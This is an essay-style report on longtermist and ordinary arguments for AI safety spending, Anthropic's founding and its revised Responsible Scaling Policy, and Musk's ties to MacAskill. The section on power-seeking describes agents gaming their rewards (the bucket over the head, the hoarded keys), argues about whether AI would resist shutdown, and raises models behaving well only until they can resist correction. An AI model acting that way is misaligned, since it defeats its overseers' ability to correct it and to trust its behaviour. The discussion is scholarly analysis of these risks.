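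Governments will pay millions of dollars to save a life, but a donor can save one with bednets for about $4,000. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume that the risk of extinction from AI is 0.1%, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk, or one chance in 100,000. That would save an expected 80,000 of the people now alive, at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of bednets. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, and the same money still removes a hundredth of it, each life costs $125. A donor who counts only people now alive therefore needs to think AI quite dangerous before choosing safety work over bednets, while a government can justify the spending much more easily.

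Alexander thought the choice between longtermist and ordinary charity would rarely be close. By his calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which the best charities could save for $30 million, and he expected the same money to do much more good if spent on existential risk. Whether he was right depends on how large the danger is, since the money would do about a third as much good as at those charities on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimates, and thirty times as much on Ord's.

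### Where the two arguments lead to different decisions

People who accept these different arguments may disagree about the value of delay. McAleese argues that someone who wants only to minimise existential risk should favour delaying superintelligence for as long as another year of safety research removes more AI risk than the year adds from other dangers. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research lowers that chance by about one percentage point a year. Ord's estimates put the risk from everything except AI at roughly 7% a century, or 0.07 of a percentage point a year. These figures imply that humanity should wait for decades, although McAleese warns that technologies such as synthetic biology could make waiting more dangerous.

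Someone who counts only present people must also weigh the deaths from old age and disease during the wait. For this reason, the best wait in Bostrom's 2026 models is usually only a few years, or none.

MacAskill argued for promoting longtermism and not just fear of extinction, partly because he worried that people who heard about the power of AI but did not care about future generations might become accelerationists. They might judge the risk small compared with the prospect of "a digital immortality of bliss". He said this view was common in Silicon Valley.

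The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which each month's pause gives researchers time to learn but leaves people exposed to existing systems. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. The benefit shrinks as the systems become more dangerous, and after about sixteen months a pause does more harm than good. Moving the computers from AI research to safety research more than doubles the rate of learning, but keeps pausing worthwhile for less than one extra month. These results favour early pauses, whereas Bostrom often recommends a late one. The model can also favour a late pause if stronger systems make safety research much more productive.

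People who accept the two arguments may also disagree about how much to spend once governments have taken the cheap precautions. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 330 expected American lives, worth about $2.3 billion at the Department of Transportation's lowest figure. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the same reduction saves 100 million lives, and almost any price seems worth paying. Shulman and Thornley describe what a strong longtermist government might do. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry even a tiny risk, or build underground colonies whose inhabitants would be permanently cut off from the world. To afford this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and the arts, and voters would remove it from office.

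They add that the extra spending would do little to reduce existential risk, partly because one precaution often makes another less useful. If an engineered disease had a 10% chance of escaping and infecting more than a thousand people, and then a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, the overall risk would be 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and a system for detecting new diseases would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

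A strong longtermist need not find this reassuring. If ordinary policy leaves an avoidable risk of even 1 in 100,000, removing it would save a billion expected lives, assuming 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. Shulman and Thornley's point about voters is harder to answer, because a policy that the next government abolishes will not protect anyone for long.

Some precautions do little for people alive now. A well-stocked refuge might save only a few thousand people from a global disaster, but they could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, and there is some reason to think they could succeed. In the British experiment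 based on Parfit's question, 23% of people thought extinction uniquely bad. That share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

Longtermists may object to some futures in which humanity survives. If everyone now alive became rich and healthy, but an AI system permanently enforced the moral opinions of 2030, someone who counts only present people might be fairly content, unless she hated those opinions. A longtermist could regard it as one of the worst things that ever happened, because a mistake in those opinions would harm people for millions of years.

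The difference between a catastrophe that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone also matters less in the ordinary argument. Nanda says longtermists care a lot about this difference, but he cares less because the collapse of civilisation seems terrible enough. He would therefore have answered Parfit's question differently than Parfit did.

### Whether AI would seek power

Both arguments depend on a reason to expect AI to turn against people. The usual reason is Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to seek power, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that the leading defences of this idea don't show that AI would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe.

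He mainly criticizes Bostrom, Carlsmith and a mathematical paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Carlsmith's argument is that companies will be able to build powerful AI agents by 2070 and will have strong incentives to do so, but that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the unsafe agents would then seek power over people, and humanity would eventually lose all control.

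Thorstad says that to show AI is likely to cause an existential catastrophe, one has to show that many kinds of intelligent agent would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but far fewer people want to rule the world than want to be paid. And although money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

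People who expect AI to cause human extinction often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One AI agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them.

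Thorstad replies that these examples involve very simple systems or very crude instructions. Modern language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and understand a good deal about morality. He gave Russell's task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best available, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

Turner and colleagues offer a mathematical argument instead. In a simplified version, an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If one randomly shuffles the values it places on the four outcomes, shutdown comes out best only a quarter of the time. They prove that, in this sense, most sets of values favour keeping options open, and suggest that capable AI systems will therefore tend to resist being switched off and to gather resources at others' expense.

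Thorstad asks what would happen if the designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the AI could only count sheep. Dreamland would offer more options than the real world, so by the same reasoning most AI systems would go there and stay. If so, designers could easily remove the danger. But if the systems would recognize that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting options does little to predict what they will do.

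Thorstad also doubts that the shuffled values matter. A man who wants to help an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing did not assign his values at random, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of an AI trained with reasonable care.

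Carlsmith can reply that he claims only that some unsafe systems will seek power, not that most intelligent agents will, and that one sufficiently capable system might be enough. GPT-4o's good answer is also weak evidence about a more capable system, which could understand morality without caring about it, as intelligent fraudsters do. Such a system might behave well only until it could resist correction, as Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence*. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

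Thorstad's criticisms also don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Nanda had conceded in 2022 that it was "by no means obvious" that AI would seek power, but found the argument plausible enough to justify at least a 1% chance of extinction. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown AI to be safe. But if the general argument about goals fails, even the 1% estimate will have to be justified by evidence about how companies train their systems and how those systems behave. The danger that people will use obedient AI to make their own rule permanent doesn't depend on this dispute, because people often want power already.

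Thorstad suggests that his doubts weaken the case for longtermism. Longtermists increasingly defend their view by stressing existential risks, and many name AI as the greatest of these. If AI is less dangerous than they think, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important.

A lower estimate of the risk from AI weakens the ordinary argument for AI safety more than the longtermist one, at least as advice to donors. Suppose Thorstad persuades a donor to lower her estimate from Ord's 10% to 0.1%. If she counts only people now alive, the cost of saving a life through AI safety rises from $125 to $12,500, and she should buy bednets. If she expects 10<sup>14</sup> future people and accepts Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, AI safety still looks 4,000 times better than bednets, because they had already assumed a risk of 0.1%. Thorstad's earlier argument, that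 humanity may face similar dangers in every later century, would reduce the longtermist figures much more.

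## Anthropic and the case for founding another AI company, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors that accepted the case for AI safety, funded OpenAI, a laboratory that was trying to build the technology these donors feared. Less than four years later Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy, left OpenAI to start another such company, Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

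Open Philanthropy mostly spends the money of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal. OpenAI would receive $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

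Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the result than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It was also willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". Longtermists use this kind of expected-value reasoning, but Open Philanthropy did not mention future generations, and a donor who cared only about people alive today could have made the same case.

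OpenAI later said that donors other than Musk had given it more than $90 million, so this grant may have supplied up to a third of that. The grant was also large by Open Philanthropy's standards. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, published by Open Philanthropy, lists Nick Beckstead as the investigator for the institute's grant. Beckstead had finished his dissertation on the far future four years earlier and was now helping to decide where Open Philanthropy's money went.

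Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it gained the endorsement of a well-known funder of safety work. In a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one contributor recalled that Altman had indeed seemed relaxed about the money and had invited Open Philanthropy to join in. Another reply credited Karnofsky with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but conceded that it is hard to show what difference a single director makes.

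Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were already close. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleague Paul Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it published the grant. It also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", though outsiders had reason to treat that judgement with some caution.

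### Why the Amodeis left OpenAI

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, then its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. They expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year. Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, also left. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them.

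The parting was polite, at least in public. Amodei told his coworkers that everyone shared the goal of safe general AI. When Fortune (2023) asked why he had left, he described a group inside OpenAI who held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. They thought models would keep improving, almost without limit, as companies trained them with more computing power. They also thought that nobody could give the models good values "just by pouring more compute into them", so somebody had to work on safety as well.

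Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company was founded because AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions did, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well". Both this explanation and Amodei's answer to Fortune express a worry about the near future, and neither depends on how many people might live in a million years.

The founders' connections with effective altruism are easier to document than any belief in longtermism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. In their twenties, he and his sister Daniela gave money through GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded to recommend charities such as those that distribute bednets. All seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought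 the term was a bit outdated. By then she had married Karnofsky, and he had joined Anthropic. In a later interview she compared the founders to people who share some of the views of a political ideology without belonging to it.

The later description fits the record better. The founders gave money as effective altruists do, and many of their employees came from the movement, but neither requires believing that the far future is especially important. Perhaps the closest Anthropic has come to longtermism is a company value about making decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", though "the long run" may mean only the next few decades.

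### Who paid for the company

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He had earlier invested in DeepMind and helped found two institutes that study existential risk. Other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in April 2022, more than four times as much as in the first. It said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. Tallinn and two of Bankman-Fried's close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

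People with strong ties to effective altruism therefore led both rounds, which raised $704 million in total. As with Musk's DeepMind shares, the investors may simply have hoped to profit, since the team had built GPT-3, then the best-known language model. But Amodei later told Fortune that when the founders started, they "didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Tallinn and Moskovitz had also both given money for AI safety, which suggests that at least some of the investment came from people who wanted a careful company to exist.

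### The argument for a careful company

Anthropic's founders believed that AI might be catastrophic and then began building it. Their reasons come down to four premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not the new company exists.
2. The chance of a catastrophe depends on who builds it.
3. A careful company at the frontier, meaning one whose models are among the most capable, can do research and set norms that outsiders cannot.
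4. Its entry does not speed up the race by more than it helps.

The premises can all be true and the benefit still be small, so it helps to write the comparison down. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if an existing company builds powerful AI first, *q* the chance if the newcomer does, and *w* the newcomer's chance of being first. Let *s* be the reduction in risk from its research and example, and *a* the risk it adds by making everyone hurry. Founding the company lowers the overall risk if

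*w*(*p* − *q*) + *s* > *a*.

Suppose again that the risk is 20% if an existing company is first and 10% if the newcomer is, but that the newcomer has only one chance in five of being first. Its greater care then lowers the risk by two percentage points. If its research lowers the risk by another point, founding the company is worthwhile as long as the extra haste it causes adds less than three. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the people who estimate them usually want to start the company.

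### Whether someone else would build it

In 2021 this was reasonable to believe. Eleven people staying out of the industry would not have stopped it, because Google, DeepMind and OpenAI were already building large models. Several of Anthropic's founders had also helped work out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, so any rich company could estimate how much a bigger budget would improve its next model.

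Anthropic's founders had helped to make AI development hard to stop. Anthropic says that the scaling results partly justified training GPT-3, and that the team behind those results led the work on it. This weakens the founders' excuse that someone would build the technology anyway, because they had just shown others how.

Even if AI is coming eventually, it does not have to come soon. Anthropic writes that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it has to prepare for the outcomes it expects. It also says that if safety turns out to be nearly impossible, its role will be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can stop dangerous development. That plan makes sense only if governments could stop it. Anthropic's case therefore requires only that no single company's absence would persuade the others to stop.

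### Whether it matters who builds it

Anthropic describes three kinds of world. In an optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough to make AI safe. In a pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. In an intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible but a great deal of careful work could prevent it. A careful developer makes a large difference only in the intermediate world, because a careless company would probably also succeed in the optimistic one and a careful company would fail in the pessimistic one. Someone who thinks the intermediate world is 50% likely should therefore roughly halve the advantage she expects from having the right people in charge.

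Some evidence suggests that Anthropic behaved differently from its rivals. It trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company used Claude for safety research and released it to the public only after the gap between Claude and other available systems had narrowed. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have released it sooner.

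But Anthropic then had 40 employees and had just raised $580 million, so it gave up fairly little by waiting. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objects that the essay hardly discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and he asks why they would resist. Anthropic's best answer was a written promise it published six months after the essay.

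### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

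Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it allowed itself up to six months of improvements to a model between full evaluations, instead of three, because frequent testing had left too little time for better testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that few employees could do so and that the main danger at this level came from misuse by outsiders. All three changes had plausible reasons, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

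Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now says it will delay a highly capable model for safety reasons in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and then only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a convincing case for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. It does not promise to stop in a close race against careless competitors.

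Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace" and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

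Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Some of the strictest security measures may be impossible for any company without government help.

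Karnofsky, who had taken the seat on OpenAI's board nine years earlier, led the work on the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, he points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he admits that readers could easily have thought the policy binding. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

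Employees seem to have described the policy as firmer than that. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic staff had called it an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists commitments that the company had abandoned, including a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before then, since a prediction made in advance counts for more.

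Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the new version of the policy at first but later changed their minds. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. A company that must take very burdensome measures once it declares that a threshold has been crossed also has a reason not to declare it, and they think it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. But it sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic says it had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

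This history weakens but doesn't refute the claim that it matters who builds AI. A careful company differs most from a careless one if it will stop when the others won't, and Anthropic has now said that it might not stop. That change follows quite naturally from the argument for founding the company. If it was better for Anthropic to join the race than to leave it to others, staying in will usually seem better than dropping out, however dangerous the race has become.

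### Research and norms at the frontier

Anthropic argues that some safety problems appear only in very capable models and that some remedies work only on them. One such remedy is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Small models do this too badly for researchers to learn much from them. If large models turn out to be dangerous, researchers will also need large models to prove it.

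This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but they could get that access at a company that already builds them. The Amodeis had it at OpenAI, where they held senior posts and Open Philanthropy had bought a seat on the board. The Amodeis' departure suggests they did not think influence from within was enough. An independent company could at least decide for itself how much to spend on safety and when to release a model.

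The evidence on norms is better. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have published one, and note that the policies provided a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's rules. Some of these companies might have written a policy anyway, but a research institute with no models of its own probably could not have set the example.

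Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied the original policy will use the new one to justify weakening their own promises but not copy its risk reports.

### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

There is little sign that Anthropic sped up AI development in its first two years. It held Claude back from release in 2022 and generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. OpenAI released ChatGPT before the public could use Claude.

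Later evidence is less favourable. Some early supporters, reportedly including Moskovitz, left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than those already available. Some employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a policy. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most common tests. Fortune now describes the company as one of the leading rivals to OpenAI and Google. The additional competition gives each company more reason to hurry.

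It is hard to know how much difference this made, because nobody can observe the same years without Anthropic. Google and OpenAI would have competed anyway, and the founders might have built equally capable models had they stayed at OpenAI. But whether the argument for founding Anthropic succeeds depends on the size of this effect. In 2023, Anthropic called the trade-off difficult and said it must make "every effort" to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but it did not estimate how much its own existence would do so.

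### An argument open to every founder

Altman had used much the same reasoning when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015. Anthropic's founders applied it to an industry that by then included OpenAI, and Musk used a version of it when he started xAI in 2023. Each founder could sincerely believe that the existing companies were not careful enough.

Critics reply that any founder can make this argument, so it justifies a race. Suppose five founders in turn accept the estimates given earlier, so that each expects to lower the risk by three percentage points, and suppose that each new company adds two points by making the others hurry. Each founder will think she has lowered the risk by one point overall. But if all five are right that their research lowers the risk by one point per company, and are no more careful than the companies they distrust, they will together have raised the risk by five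 points, because haste adds ten points and research removes only five.

None of them needs to be a longtermist. The comparison is only between chances of catastrophe, so the result is the same whether a catastrophe would mean the loss of eight billion lives or 10<sup>14</sup>.

Longtermism makes founding a new AI company harder to justify if the company would also bring the benefits of superintelligence sooner. As in Bostrom's comparison of speed and safety, someone who counts only people now alive might accept a little extra risk to help those who would otherwise die before the benefits arrived, but a longtermist should not.

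Anthropic answers the charge of racing by saying that companies can also compete to be safer, which it calls a "race to the top". The spread of safety policies after 2023 is evidence that this can happen. But companies copy a precaution most readily when it is a small burden, and Anthropic said it dropped the pause because a company cannot take the most demanding precautions alone. It says the best solution is for outside bodies to judge whether each developer's systems are safe, probably through national regulation. Williams and Freund agree that this is a collective action problem, and therefore think Anthropic should push harder for strong rules than it has. In September 2026, five years after co-founding Anthropic, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to coordinate the pace of progress.

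## Musk's endorsement of What We Owe the Future, 2022

Musk publicly associated himself with longtermism in August 2022, in a ten-word statement. Anthropic's founders kept some distance from the movement that produced the philosophy.

### The post of 2 August

On 29 April 2022, MacAskill announced on Twitter that people could pre-order *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that the book argued for longtermism, and he called improving the long-run future "a key moral priority". On 2 August, Musk (2022) reposted the announcement and added, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." Musk had 108 million followers, according to The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*.

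The book was not yet on sale; Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022) gives its publication date as 16 August. Musk did not say whether he had read it. He may have had an advance copy, since he already knew MacAskill and people don't usually call a book worth reading unless they have looked at it. But MacAskill's announcement introduced a series of posts about the book, and someone who had seen only those could have written the same ten words.

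The announcement also used the weaker of MacAskill's two definitions, so agreeing with it implies fairly little. Some journalists described a broader endorsement. The Conversation wrote that Musk had claimed MacAskill's effective altruism was a close match for his own philosophy, and The New York Times wrote that he had called MacAskill's "giving philosophy" similar to his own. Musk was commenting on a book about longtermism and did not mention giving.

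### Bostrom's paper and the Twitter messages

Ten weeks earlier, on 24 May, Musk had reposted a tweet linking to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. A 2025 Deccan Herald profile of Musk reads as if he called the paper "Likely the most important paper ever written", but Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) attributes those words to the tweet he reposted. Émile Torres, who wrote the Salon article, is a former longtermist who became one of the movement's harshest critics, and had every reason to attribute the phrase to Musk if Musk had written it.

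Torres concedes that a repost is not always an endorsement but thinks this one was, and argues that the paper fits Musk's hurry to settle Mars. It fits only in part, because Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed. His argument supports hurrying to Mars only if doing so makes humanity's survival more likely. Musk claims that it would, so he could have agreed with Bostrom's conclusion, but he could also have shared the link because he liked the title.

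MacAskill and Musk met in 2015 at a conference for effective altruists, where Musk spoke on a panel about the risks of AI. They later got to know each other better through Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player and effective altruist who briefly advised Musk on philanthropy. Because of this acquaintance, MacAskill was able to text Musk directly in March 2022.

Musk had just run a Twitter poll about the company's approach to free speech. On 29 March MacAskill wrote to him that "my collaborator Sam Bankman-Fried" had been potentially interested for a while in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Forkast reports that MacAskill gave Musk Bankman-Fried's contact details and suggested a joint effort. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill passed on that $1 billion to $3 billion would be easy and up to $8 billion was possible without outside financing.

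The larger sum was 57 times the $140 million that Bankman-Fried's foundation had given away by that autumn. MacAskill later explained that Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a good investment and would leave him with more money to donate. Bankman-Fried may also have wanted to make Twitter better for the world.

Nothing came of the introduction. A banker at Morgan Stanley also recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk and mentioned a possible investment of up to $10 billion. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) reports that the two men then spoke by phone, and Bankman-Fried told Musk he was no longer interested. At one point Musk texted Bankman-Fried, "Sorry, who is sending this message?" The messages became public in late September, during Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete the purchase, Fortune (2022) reported.

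These messages show that MacAskill, a leading longtermist, had access to Musk four months before the endorsement and used it to help a donor do business. They show less about Musk, who asks about Bankman-Fried's money but not about philosophy in the messages that newspapers quoted.

### What the book advises

MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* for general readers, and his practical advice is cautious. Because people know so little about the distant future, he recommends actions that look good on almost any view of it, such as cutting carbon emissions. He also recommends keeping options open and learning more before making irreversible choices. For society, this means working on AI safety, protecting against engineered diseases, and trying to prevent war between great powers. For individuals, he thinks donations and career choice usually matter more than changes in personal consumption,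 and he also lists political activism, spreading good ideas and having children as ways to help.

On the last page he asks how much people today should sacrifice for future generations, and says he doesn't know. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the question made little practical difference for now. He said society might be spending 0.1% of its resources on the long-term future, and he would be "a very happy man" if that rose to 1%.

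MacAskill is more sympathetic to strong longtermism than a reader of the book might guess. Samuel (2022) reports in *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, a Vox article, that he thinks the view is probably right. In the 2019 version of their academic paper, he and Greaves wrote that people evaluating an action could often simply ignore its effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, except to break ties. Samuel noticed that they left this passage out of the 2021 version, and MacAskill told her they had feared it would mislead the public. She thought it accurately described what the argument implies.

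Nothing in Musk's post suggests that he knew about this stronger view, so it is fairer to compare his statements with the position MacAskill defends in the book.

### Extinction from AI

Musk and MacAskill's closest point of agreement is that AI could be catastrophic. Musk had been warning about it since 2014, and in 2023 he said that AI far smarter than any human was "potentially the most pressing" existential risk. MacAskill also ranks AI among the greatest dangers, although in an endnote he puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at only around 3% this century. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk in 2025 how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, Musk said 20%, with an 80% chance of "extreme prosperity for all".

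The two figures measure slightly different things, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. A larger difference is that Musk allowed for only two outcomes, while MacAskill also fears that AI could make one set of values permanent. That might happen in a world where everyone is rich, which would count as a success under Musk's answer to Cruz.

### Mars as insurance

Musk calls a settlement on Mars life insurance for life as a whole. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that settling Mars was "a race against time", because a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline might end civilisation's ability to reach the planet before a colony could support itself. On Fox News he also said that the expanding Sun will eventually burn the Earth, though he admitted that this is several hundred million years away.

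Longtermists share the aim of not leaving everyone on one vulnerable planet, but many doubt that Mars is the right place to start. On Ord's estimates, a Martian city that protected civilisation perfectly against nuclear war and every natural danger would remove a risk of about 0.11% over the next century, roughly a ninetieth of the risk he attributes to AI. It might help more against an engineered pandemic, which he considers a larger danger. But a sealed refuge on Earth could do much the same, and its occupants would still have air and water outside. A hostile superintelligence could probably reach people in either the refuge or the Martian city.

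MacAskill also sees some reason to delay the first serious attempts at settling space. In *What We Owe the Future*, he lists them among the events that might lock in particular values, since the first settlers could shape whatever grows from their colony. His public reply to Musk's post included near-term space settlement among their disagreements. Both men want humanity to survive for a very long time, but they disagree about whether settling Mars soon would help.

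### The spread of consciousness

Musk and MacAskill sound most alike on the survival of consciousness. Musk says he wants to "preserve the light of consciousness". MacAskill writes in the book that if humanity died out, "the brief and slender flame of consciousness" might go out forever, and the universe might permanently lose its understanding of itself. Both also hope for a large future civilisation.

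Musk's reasons differ from MacAskill's. In a 2022 TED interview, Musk said his driving philosophy was "to expand the scope and scale of consciousness", biological and digital, so that we can better understand the universe and learn what questions to ask about it. MacAskill cares mostly about whether future lives go well, and argues that a bigger civilisation is better only if its people have good enough lives.

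If a later civilisation filled the galaxy with digital minds that were brilliant at physics but miserable, it would have succeeded by the standard Musk gave in the interview, because there would be more consciousness and a better understanding of the universe. MacAskill would regard it as a catastrophe. Musk would very likely object to the misery too, but to explain why, he would need a value that his stated philosophy leaves out.

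### Falling birth rates

In 2022 Musk wrote that population collapse from low birth rates was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming". He had eight children at the time and 13 by 2025. He told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that without new humans "there's no humanity". Fortune (2024) reported that he urged everyone in the audience at a conference in May 2024 to have at least three children.

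MacAskill also thinks that raising children well can be a way of doing good. He worries about falling birth rates because fewer people means fewer researchers and slower progress. Humanity could then get stuck for centuries with the technology to destroy itself but not the technology to protect itself.

Low birth rates are a slower danger than the others he discusses. If women had 1.5 children each on average, and about 2.1 were needed to keep the population steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. After ten generations, or about three centuries, eight billion people would become about 280 million. That would be a drastic fall, but people would have time to change course, and even afterwards the survivors could have larger families. A longtermist therefore has less reason to fear low birth rates than an event that nobody can undo.

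Torres gives a more sinister reading. On the day he shared Bostrom's paper, Musk also remarked that richer people have fewer children. Torres connects this with a 2002 passage in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among possible existential risks. Torres acknowledges that Musk has not talked about desirable and undesirable people. The connection is weak, because Musk's other remarks are about too few people of any kind, for Earth and for Mars. MacAskill shares the concern about too few people but gives a different account of what would go wrong.

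### Moral uncertainty

MacAskill declines to call himself simply a utilitarian because he takes seriously the possibility that he is wrong about ethics. He writes that "the ends do not always justify the means" and that people should respect limits, such as the rule against harming others, even when trying to improve the future.

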